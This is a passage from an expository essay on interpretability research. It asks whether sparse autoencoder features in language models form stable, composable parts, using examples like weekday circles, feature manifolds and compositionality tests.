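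The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data have features in common. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on separate sets of texts, for example with and without Wikipedia material. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions in one dictionary had a match in another. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15 percent of directions matched, and the median was 1 percent. PCA is a weak baseline because its directions are known to change with the data. The comparison shows that SAE features depend less on the choice of texts than PCA directions do, but a method could achieve that without finding atoms.

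To test the third prediction, that dictionaries recover both parents and children, the researchers used three hierarchies with known categories: the first one or two letters of a word, the continent and country of a city, and the biological classification of a species. For each category, they chose the single best feature and tested it on new examples. On average, features from the two largest dictionaries identified the categories best at every level of each hierarchy.

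A parent feature for the letter "a" disappears and then returns as the dictionary grows. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 features, one feature caught at least 88 percent of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the best feature for "a" still caught all the "ah" words but only 24 percent of the "ab" words, 34 percent of the "ap" words and 39 percent of the "as" words. In the largest dictionary, one feature again caught at least 93 percent of each group. We would not expect this return from ordinary feature splitting.

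In the continent test, Peng and colleagues embedded each city name in a question, such as "what continent is Paris in", because no SAE could reliably detect the continent without the question. These dictionaries therefore do not reliably represent "Europe" when "Paris" appears without such a question, but a schema with a rule about continents would need them to.

### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues explain the disappearing parent with "molecules", learned directions that mix several atoms. A composite feature is one kind of molecule. In their example, a model has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and the dictionary has room for one, two or three features.

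| Features available | What the dictionary learns | Is any feature active on both cats and dogs? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | yes |
| 2 | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | no |
| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | yes |

With two features, both molecules still contain the "pet" direction, but no feature responds to pets in general. On this account, splitting and absorption are stages that a growing dictionary passes through.

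Molecules would also explain why some features respond to loosely related things. One feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary responded to the word "transform", to the Transformers films and to electrical transformers. The researchers approximated its direction as a weighted sum of 17 features from the largest dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The largest weights were 0.68 for "transform", 0.20 for the Transformers franchise, 0.17 for change and 0.16 for electrical transformers.

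This analysis assumes that the features of the largest dictionary are atoms, which the theory has to establish. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, using meta-SAEs to break the features of a large dictionary down into broader ones. Linear algebra alone does not determine which features are the atoms. If "pet + cat" is the sum of the atoms "pet" and "cat", then "pet" is equally "pet + cat" minus "cat", and Peng and colleagues allowed such subtractions by including negative weights in their fits.

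Small dictionaries can form mixtures even when atoms exist. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer features than there are true concepts merges concepts that tend to occur together, and that the merging is more severe in narrower SAEs. We should therefore expect less of the recovery principle in small dictionaries, where the feature for even a common atom may include traces of the atoms that occur with it.

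### When too few features may be active

The molecular account depends on the number of active features allowed (k) as well as dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues also set k to 128 for the smaller dictionaries, the "a" feature was no longer temporarily lost. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features.

The sidewalk example shows why a larger dictionary might not help if k is too low. Suppose a tree and a sidewalk appear together in half of all scenes and each appears alone in a quarter. Their atoms are at right angles and always have strength 1. The table gives the average squared error for different dictionaries.

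| Dictionary | One active feature | Two active features |
|---|---|---|
| "tree", "sidewalk" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "tree", "sidewalktree" | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| "tree", "sidewalk", "sidewalktree" | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature can be active at a time, the composite works better than the missing atom. Adding a third feature gives a perfect reconstruction, but the composite stays, and neither "tree" nor "sidewalk" is active when both are in view. If two features can be active at a time, the atoms alone are enough.

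Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated the problem with artificial data in *Sparse but Wrong*. The data had five concepts, with an average of two active at a time, and the first concept tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active features, and training mixed the first concept's direction into the other four features. When the first concept instead tended to be absent if another was present, training subtracted its direction from the other four features.

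In a larger simulation, an average of 11 of 50 concepts were active. When limited to five active features, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that if the limit is too low, small changes away from the correct dictionary reduce the error, so starting training from the correct dictionary does not help. Setting the limit too high also caused mixing, but many features remained correct.

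They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which generate text, unlike the embedding models. Mixing should make directions more alike, so they measured the average similarity between pairs of features. It rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active per token. Features were also most useful for classifying text at around 200, while many public SAEs activate fewer than 100. Similarity is more useful for detecting that the limit on active features is too low than for finding the right limit, because in one layer of Gemma it barely changed over a wide range of higher values. A limit of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others.

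That last observation is difficult to reconcile with a theory that assumes a single correct K. The experiments of Peng and colleagues do not identify one either. Raising k to 128 in the smaller dictionaries kept the "a" feature intact but reduced the share of persistent directions in five of six comparisons. For the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary, the share fell from 72.6 to 58.7 percent. "Appropriate sparsity" therefore needs a definition that does not depend on which prediction one wants to confirm.

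### Is a matching feature the same feature?

A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, so the molecules "pet + cat" and "Tuesday visit" can count as matches for "pet" and "Tuesday". A feature can therefore persist on this measure while changing from an atom into a molecule. It can also keep its direction but stop activating on most of its cases. In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the "a" feature mostly shared the direction of its counterpart in the largest dictionary, with a weight of 0.92, but failed to activate on three quarters of the "ab" words.

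Peng and colleagues also compared features by when they were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. At 4,096 features, 59.7 percent of the Gemini features and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron features persisted. This comparison is more relevant to schemata, but two features can pass it despite large differences. Suppose mentions of each weekday are equally common, rare in the texts as a whole, and always activate a "weekday" feature equally. A version that is never active for Tuesday has a correlation of about 0.89 with the complete one. A version that misses two of the five days has a correlation of about 0.77, so Tom's rule could fail for two weekdays even though its feature counts as persistent.

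Artificial data give an idea of what to expect if atoms exist. In one simulation with 4,096 known atoms and the correct k, Peng and colleagues found that on average about 94 to 96 percent of features persisted by activity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The percentage was much lower for the real embeddings. This could be because k was wrong, because there are many more atoms than any of the dictionaries could hold, or because there is no fixed set of atoms.

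SAEs do less well on other artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark whose known features overlap, form hierarchies and tend to occur together. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied four types of SAE to it, the average similarity between true features and their best-matching SAE features ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. TopK with k = 100 scored highest, and the lowest-scoring SAE still explained 77 percent of the variance. Atoms can therefore exist even when SAEs recover them imperfectly, but a feature from a trained SAE may be a poor copy of an atom.

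Even a perfect match would not show that a model computes with the feature. An embedding model's vector is its final output, so no later layer uses it, and Peng and colleagues did not test the effects of changing features. It is also unclear whether a "Tuesday" feature from a whole-text embedding could fill a slot, since it may only show that the text concerns Tuesday. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

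*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies such activations with a different theory of atoms. Its stability score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a dictionary's directions can be told apart when several are active. On Wikipedia text, TopK SAEs scored 39 for Gemma 2 2B and 49 for Gemma 2 9B. SAEs that learn a threshold for each feature and allow negative strengths scored 99.8 for both models. These results suggest that the kind of SAE Peng and colleagues used is not the best one for finding atoms, though the score does not measure whether a second SAE would find the same directions.

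Hu and colleagues also compared their atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe word meanings using basic semantic units. A few atoms matched one of these units. More often, several atoms from different layers together represented a single unit. If "weekday" is represented this way, a dictionary for one layer would not contain it as a single feature, however large the dictionary was.

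## Can separate features represent the days of the week?

Even if an SAE has one reliable feature for each day, seven separate features don't contain the order of the week, which VISIT needs to work out Mara's next visit. Several language models appear to store the days in a circle, which contains that order, but an SAE can split that circle into separate features.

### One rotation or seven rules

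Number the days from Monday (0) to Sunday (6) and put day j on a circle of radius 1, at angle 2πj/7:

day j = (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

"Two days later" is then the same operation for every day, a rotation by 4π/7, or about 103 degrees:

x′ = −0.223x − 0.975y  and  y′ = 0.975x − 0.223y

Tuesday is at (0.623, 0.782). Rotating it by 4π/7 takes it to (−0.901, 0.434), which is Thursday. Saturday is at angle 10π/7, so the same rotation completes a full turn and takes it to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week.

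On the circle, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Seven features at right angles are all equally far from one another, so swapping the labels "Tuesday" and "Sunday" would not change any of the distances. All 5,040 ways of reordering the seven labels preserve these equal distances, but only 14 preserve the distances on the circle, namely seven rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and seven reflections. With separate features, "two days later" is a table of seven entries that the features themselves do not determine.

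An SAE could describe the circle with as few as three features. Two are not enough because ReLU never produces a negative strength, so two directions can reach only the points in the wedge between them. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can reach the whole plane. If they point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, representing Tuesday takes a strength of 1.07 on the first and 0.90 on the second, for a total activity of about 1.98. A separate "Tuesday" feature would need a strength of only 1. Averaged over the week, the total activity is 1.64 with three shared directions and 1 with seven separate ones. If the dictionary has room for four more features, the activity penalty therefore favours a feature for each day even when the model stores a circle, so finding seven day features in an SAE doesn't show that the model has seven unconnected labels.

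### When does a feature need two dimensions?

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so a plane alone doesn't show that a concept needs both dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a stricter definition. They let a feature assign several numbers to each input on which it is active, such as two coordinates. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of these conditions:

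- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two cases that never occur together, and b is zero throughout one of them. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. A circle with points all the way round is irreducible because the coordinates constrain each other (if x is 1, y must be 0) and because no straight line contains a large share of the points.

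Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information, in bits, between the two coordinates across all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other, so it is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around a straight line. Irreducible features have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

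| Feature | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, irreducible | 2.68 bits | 0.18 |
| Days of the week in GPT-2 | 0.95 bits | 0.475 |
| Artificial, a mixture | 0.37 bits | 0.64 |

The scores for the days fall between those for the two artificial cases. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would have a mixture index of 2/7, or 0.29, because a thin band can hold only two of them. The measured points are more concentrated than these, so the scores alone give only moderate support for an irreducible circle.

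Engels and colleagues tested whether the positions between the seven days on the ring have any meaning, or whether the ring is only an arrangement of seven labels. They gave the open model Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". In a late layer, the early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next, so the positions between days do have a meaning, at least in that layer.

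### Finding circles in a dictionary

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find the circles. They reasoned that an SAE would cover a circle with many features, and that features for nearby points would have similar directions. They therefore grouped features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and used PCA to look at the resulting shapes.

For GPT-2, the researchers divided about 25,000 features into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half. Three of these groups formed circles in the right order: the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 groups when the two scores were combined. The method also found the days and months in Mistral 7B. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, so a general term can sit among the specific ones.

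The method doesn't need a list of the days in advance, but it does need a suitable similarity threshold. In Mistral 7B, a threshold that was too low merged the days into one huge group with everything else, and one that was too high split them up.

An experiment with an artificial circle shows why individual features are a poor guide to such a shape. An SAE with only two features reconstructed the circle by shifting its bias so that both features stayed active at every point. An SAE for a language model has one bias for all inputs, so it can't make a separate shift for every circle. With ten features, the SAE spread them around the circle and activated only some at each point, which lowered the sparsity loss from 1.93 to about 1.27. Changing the random seed changed where the ten features fell on the circle.

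### Does the model calculate with the circle?

A schema needs relations that the model can use. Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every interval up to a full week or year.

| Model | Weekday questions correct, out of 49 | Month questions correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
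| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has circles for both concepts and still does about as well as guessing, so having a circle is not enough.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle in the activation vector of the starting day or month. They then replaced the point on the circle with the point for a different day or month, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. If the model reads the starting day or month from the circle, its answer should change accordingly. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector. When they moved the point inside or outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answers indicated that the model reads the day from the point's angle.

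The plane from the SAE group also worked. The measure is the model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so lower is better. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, this difference was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a probe trained directly on that layer. When Engels and colleagues used the same plane and probe in layer 6, the difference was −2.32 with the plane but 0.03 with the probe. This is good evidence that a group of features can identify something the model uses, and that the result isn't tied to a single layer.

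The interventions show where the model reads the starting day, but not that it computes the answer by rotating the circle. Its mistakes suggest that it doesn't. Mistral 7B correctly named the day that comes one or two days after every starting day. But it was wrong about the day that comes seven days after every starting day, even though a seven-day rotation would return to the same point. Llama 3 8B was wrong about the day that comes two days after Thursday, Friday and Saturday, whereas an exact rotation would work equally well from any starting day.

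*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B represents days and months on circles, but it answers calendar questions with ordinary base-10 addition. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 back to February's position on the circle. The same mechanism handles plain sums, and transplanting activations between sums and calendar questions has predictable results.

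If Llama handles days in this way, the day features need not encode the order of the week. Seven separate features could supply the input, provided that later layers convert each day to a number and each sum back to a day. With intervals of one to seven days, this takes seven entries for the days and 13 for the possible sums (2 to 14) to answer all 49 questions. As with Phillips's numbered playing cards, the structure would be in the functions that read the parts, and a schema made only of the seven features would leave those functions out.

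Bhalla and colleagues report more direct evidence that positions between days matter. They moved activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B step by step along a straight line from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. But blending two unconnected labels in this way could also change the probabilities smoothly, so the test doesn't distinguish a circle from separate features.

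### Why text produces circles

The circles may come from how often words appear near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so January and February occur together about as often as July and August. The paper proves that when this pattern holds, word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from its neighbours in text, must arrange a repeating series in circles.

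The plural matters. For seven equally spaced days, with θ = 2πj/7, the theory gives up to three circles at once:

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, a₃ sin 3θ)

One week makes one turn around the first circle, two around the second and three around the third. The text determines the radii a₁, a₂ and a₃. If words for nearby days occur together more often, and this effect fades gradually with distance, the first circle is the largest. This is why plots of the two main components show a simple ring.

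This formula connects the circle with separate features. The squared distance between two days that are d steps apart is

2 Σₙ aₙ² (1 − cos(2πnd/7))

If all three radii equal a, the squared distance between any two different days is 7a², so the days are equally far apart, as seven separate labels would be. If only the first radius is above zero, the days form a single ring. A model can be anywhere between these two cases, depending on how much larger the first circle is than the others. A dictionary with one feature for each day does not show this difference in size.

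At least two of the circles can be measured for the months of the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) compared the theory with word vectors from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The months' positions in the first two circles had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the predicted positions, compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the first circle and 66 degrees in the second. The theory predicts 30 and 60 degrees, respectively.

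The order of the months doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, though the test left out the ambiguous word "May". Other words carry the same information, since "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August". The proofs cover word embeddings but not language models, which also adjust their vectors to context. Karkada and colleagues do show that the predicted shapes resemble those in language models.

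### Capture, shattering and dilution

The days of the week are one case of the general problem of how SAE features relate to a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct every point on it, and tiles the manifold if different features represent different regions.

Tiling has two forms. In shattering, the regions hardly overlap, as when each day has one feature of its own. In dilution, several partly redundant features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. For example, Tuesday might activate one feature for Monday and Tuesday, a second for Tuesday and Wednesday, and a third for the first half of the week.

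The number of features needed for capture depends on the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold. One angle specifies a point on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so capture needs two directions. A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has two angles and needs four directions in the version Bhalla and colleagues use. They prove that capture follows if the dictionary contains the right directions, reconstructs accurately and has no two directions that are too similar. For a circle, the similarity must be below 1/3. The proof uses an idealised encoder and allows negative strengths. With a ReLU, which rules out negative strengths, two features capture a full circle only if the bias moves the circle off centre, and three features at 120 degrees to each other are too similar for the theorem to apply.

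The first test used 48 artificial manifolds: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss-roll spirals, helices, disks and line segments, each in six versions. Every artificial activation vector had 128 dimensions and combined points from four of the manifolds. The SAEs trained on these vectors were TopK SAEs with 512 features and limits of 3 to 25 active features. They captured the manifolds best when the limit was near four. With lower limits, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with higher limits the features became redundant. A limit of four is still too low to capture most combinations completely, since a combination of four circles needs eight directions.

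For their tests on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and five types of SAE: the standard type with an activity penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each concept, they chose the most useful features one at a time and measured how well they could rebuild the manifold from them alone. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after they had chosen as many features as capture would require. They conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds.

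Representing the days of the week can require seven features even though the days lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Suppose each day has one feature and we keep only those for Monday and Wednesday. Their directions span the whole plane, but neither feature is active when the input is Friday, so Friday is missing from the reconstruction. We need all seven features to recover all seven days, and more if several features share each day. The test therefore measures when features are active as well as their directions.

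Individual features in these SAEs specialised in particular days. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Together, these features can identify a year, but someone who looked at just one last-digit feature would find only a repeating digit.

### Putting the pieces back together

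If an SAE has tiled a manifold, researchers have to work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week by grouping features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method can fail, because the features that capture a plane may be at right angles, and features for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. They instead looked at which features are active together.

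Their method borrows the Ising model from the physics of magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j go together once the model has accounted for all the other features. The couplings are mostly positive in a captured manifold, because the features are active together, and mostly negative in a shattered one, because when one feature is active, the others are not. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

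These couplings resemble the weights in Rumelhart and colleagues' network of room descriptors, so Barsalou's objection to such networks applies to them too. The couplings also don't put the days in order. If exactly one of seven equally common day features is active at a time, every pair has the same negative coupling, so Tuesday is no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. The couplings could then identify the days as a group, but their order would have to come from the features' directions.

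In a small comparison, Bhalla and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the three best features for each of days, colours and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. In a search without labels, however, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers do not name days among the recovered groups.

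They call this kind of recovery an unreliable workaround. A feature that responds to parts of several manifolds creates misleading links between their groups. Dilution, which is what they found in the language model, is the hardest case because its mixture of positive and negative couplings doesn't form clear groups. They would prefer a method that looks for geometric objects from the start, and some researchers have begun to build autoencoders that do this.

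### Are separate day features good enough?

A defender of separate features can reply that filling a slot mainly requires specifying the day. "Mara visits Tom on Tuesday" doesn't involve modular arithmetic. A feature active for Tuesday and no other day identifies the filler, and the model can store calendar information elsewhere. The base-10 mechanism in Llama shows that this separation is realistic.

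Separate features have some advantages over a single circle. Suppose Tom is free on Tuesday and Thursday. Adding those two points on the circle gives a vector of length 1.25 that points exactly at Wednesday, whereas two separate features would keep the two days distinct. Now suppose he has guests only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. No straight line separates these three points on the circle from the other four, but with separate features it is enough to add up three strengths. The second and third circles would remove both problems, but by making the days more like separate labels.

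| What VISIT may need | Seven separate features | Position on one circle |
|---|---|---|
| Which day it is | the active feature | the angle |
| Guests on weekdays only | a list of five features | one straight boundary |
| Guests on Monday, Wednesday and Friday only | a list of three features | several boundaries |
| Two free days at once | two active features | Tuesday and Thursday look like Wednesday |
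| A visit two days later | a table of seven entries | one rotation |
| The nearest alternative to Tuesday | a table of distances | the closest points |
| Late on Monday evening | no value of its own | a point between Monday and Tuesday |

The reply works for the first four rows. In the next two, separate features don't encode which day comes next or how far apart two days are, so a schema has to get this from a table or a later computation. In the last row, a lookup isn't possible because the schema has no filler for a time between two days. It would need more features for mornings and evenings, and a larger table to relate them.

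Day features can therefore serve as fillers in a schema, but they are not a complete account of the concept of a day. In VISIT, they could record when Mara comes but would not explain how the model computes when she comes back.

### A group or a subspace as the part

The alternative is to treat the whole circle as the primitive. The primitive would then be a plane in activation space, or the group of features that covers it, and Tuesday would be a position in that plane. This is closer to Barsalou's idea of an attribute with values than seven separate features are, since every position in the plane is a time of the week.

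Groups of features also do better than single features on the test of stable identity. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for the same model and found little agreement between their individual features. But when they compared only points on one manifold, the relationships between those points were very similar across SAEs. Different SAEs may therefore lack a common "Tuesday" feature and still represent Tuesday in the same place relative to the other days, which is the kind of stability a schema needs from its day slot.

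It is less clear that the part should be the group of features rather than the space they span. For the days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues compared the strengths of three selected features with the original activation vectors projected onto the space those features span. The projection recovered the shape better, so the original vector is a better record than the feature strengths, as it was for the "weekday" direction.

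A plane isn't a complete primitive either. Because a reflection preserves all the distances on the circle, the shape alone doesn't determine whether time runs clockwise or anticlockwise. It also doesn't specify a starting day or the rotation for "two days later". In category theory terms, the plane could implement the object Day, but it doesn't supply the arrows from Day to Day. Researchers would have to find those in the layers that use the plane, and in Llama 3.1 8B those layers seem to add numbers instead of rotating anything.

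### How many concepts are curved?

An account of schemata could handle days and months separately if they were the only exceptions. Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 groups of features in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral 7B, and the only clear exceptions they found were days, months and years. They were unsure whether curved concepts are rare or whether their method misses most of them, for example because it looks at only two dimensions at a time.

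Bhalla and colleagues started from concepts that they expected to vary continuously, so we can't tell from their examples how common such concepts are, although they describe manifolds as ubiquitous. Their nine cases also differ in shape. Days form a circle, years a helix and colours a curved bowl, while the paper lists temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines. In principle, one direction is enough to represent a straight line, even if an SAE splits it into several features.

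The theory of word statistics predicts a matching shape for any set of words with a regular pattern of co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues found open curves for historical years and curved sheets for places. Storan and colleagues derived interlocking rings for the 24 major and minor chords and found them in vectors trained on Bach's chorales, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the prediction. They also analysed how seven language models represent stars and other celestial objects, and five showed the patterns that the theory predicts for positions on a sphere.

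These examples mostly concern time, space, quantity and perception. People's names have no comparable order, so separate features for Mara and Tom may lose little in the host and guest slots. But some of a person's attributes, such as age, vary continuously, so a schema that depends on them would have the same problem as the day slot. Nobody has yet estimated what share of a model's concepts are curved. For a particular schema, that share matters less than whether the schema's rules use order and distance. The rule "come back two days later" uses both, while "only a friend may be the host" uses neither.

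## Do features combine predictably in new combinations?

If features combine predictably, those for Mara, Thursday and visiting should represent Mara's first visit on a Thursday as reliably as they represent familiar events. The simplest way to combine them is addition, where the vector for the event is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts.

### The additive condition

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. If R(c) is the vector for concept c, two concepts are compositional when some positive weights w₁ and w₂ satisfy

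R(c₁ and c₂) = w₁ R(c₁) + w₂ R(c₂)

The definition lets each pair have its own weights, but predicting a new combination requires weights that stay the same from pair to pair. With fixed weights, the vectors for a Tuesday visit and a Thursday visit differ in the same way as the vectors for a Tuesday meeting and a Thursday meeting, so any three of these vectors determine the fourth.

Stein and colleagues first checked whether the vectors in real models meet the condition. They used images of coloured shapes, photographs of birds of various colours and sizes, and true and false statements on three topics. CLIP, a model that relates images to text, turned the images into vectors, and Llama 2 13B Chat did the same for the statements. The researchers averaged the vectors of all images of red objects to get a reference vector for "red", and did the same for "sphere" and "red sphere". They then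 used a linear model to detect each combination from a vector's similarity to the reference vectors for its two parts. They repeated the test with vectors from methods that find concepts without labels. The table gives the mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the concept vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
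| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

None of these methods, including dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, matched the labelled averages. The models' vectors therefore combined better than the extracted concepts suggested. The evidence is much weaker for language than for images because even the labelled averages scored only 0.625 on the statements, compared with 0.461 for random vectors.

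A method can find the right individual concepts and still fail this test. On the coloured shapes, matrix factorisation found concepts that separated images with a property from images without it well, with an average score of up to 0.907, where guessing gives 0.5. But it was the worst of the four methods at predicting combinations.

The labelled averages for colours were also almost at right angles to those for shapes, while any two colours had a cosine similarity of about −0.5. Stein and colleagues had first subtracted the overall average, so the vectors for three equally common colours must add up to zero. If those vectors have the same length, they point 120 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of −0.5. The right angles between colours and shapes do not follow from the subtraction, but they fit Barsalou's distinction between attributes and values, since an object can be both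 red and a sphere but not both red and blue.

Some phrases should not pass the test. Stein and colleagues note that the meaning of "hot dog" is not the sum of the meanings of "hot" and "dog". A plain sum also does not record whether "small blue car" groups "small" with "blue" or "blue" with "car".

### Why an exact sum can be hard to read

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) shows that a linear probe can misread a vector even when the vector is an exact sum of its parts. The paper's smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. In a version adapted to VISIT, "visit" has the direction (2, 0), "Tuesday" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "Mara" has (−0.5, −0.87), with strengths v, t and m between 0 and 1. The training texts combine visits with Tuesday, and Tuesday with Mara, but never mention a visit by Mara.

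A probe must classify whether v is above 0.5. It can do this perfectly on the training texts by checking whether x + 0.58y is above 1 for each vector (x, y).

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| visit and Tuesday | 2v |
| Tuesday and Mara | −m |
| visit and Mara (new) | 2v − m |

When Mara is present at full strength, the result for her visit cannot exceed 1, so the probe misses the visit however strong v is. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe misses half of the visits it should find in the new combination, and its accuracy is 75 percent.

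More dimensions reduce this problem, but linear probes need many of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, linear probes need about 20,000 dimensions, while a method that exploits sparsity would need only about 920. A typical language model has around 4,096. These estimates are rough because they leave out unknown constant factors.

### Holding out combinations

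SAEs do exploit sparsity, so they might cope better with new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activation vectors whose true concepts and directions they knew. Each vector was a sum of a few active concepts with random strengths between 0 and 1. In the training set, the first concept on the list appeared with concepts from the first half but never with those from the second half, which appeared only in other vectors. The test set combined the first concept with concepts from the second half, so only the combinations were new. This is like training on Mara's visits from Monday to Wednesday and other people's visits all week, then testing on Mara's visits on the remaining days.

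The researchers compared the SAE's fixed, one-pass encoder with an algorithm called FISTA, which solves the problem afresh for each vector, using only that vector and a dictionary:

1. Set the strength of every feature to zero.
2. Change all the strengths slightly in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error.
3. Move every strength towards zero by a small fixed amount, stopping at zero.
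4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 100 times or more.

A feature can switch off during this process and switch back on later, so early mistakes can be corrected. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true strengths were 2 for "Tuesday" and 1 for "guest", but the SAE's encoder missed "guest", giving a loss of 0.78. If we minimise the same loss from scratch, without allowing negative strengths, we get 1.875 for "Tuesday" and 0.875 for "guest", and the loss falls to about 0.29.

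### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

If the fixed encoder were the only problem, running FISTA with the SAE's own dictionary would solve it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each method by how well its features tracked the true concepts. A score of 1 means that every concept correlates perfectly with a feature of its own.

| Dictionary | How the strengths were found | Approximate score |
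|---|---|---|
| Learned by an SAE | the SAE's encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA, starting from the encoder's answer | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned together with FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| The true directions | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

The last row is for familiar combinations. On new ones, the true dictionary still scored at least 0.83, and a classifier using the strengths computed with it was about 97 percent accurate, with anything from 50 to 10,000 concepts. So the new combinations were solvable. The SAE's directions were wrong, so changing the encoder did not close the gap. Their lengths were about right, and substituting the true lengths made no difference.

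More data did not help the SAEs much either. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the scores for ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 training vectors. The score for the dictionary learned with FISTA rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 vectors. In the example with three concepts, an SAE with an extra encoder layer recovered the combinations it had trained on almost perfectly, but it mapped every vector from the new combination to one of those.

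TopK was a partial exception. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and its dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations, far above its own encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also report that FISTA consistently improved on the SAE encoders across different numbers of concepts, mostly for new combinations. FISTA therefore seems to narrow the gap without closing it, and to help most when the dictionary is already good.

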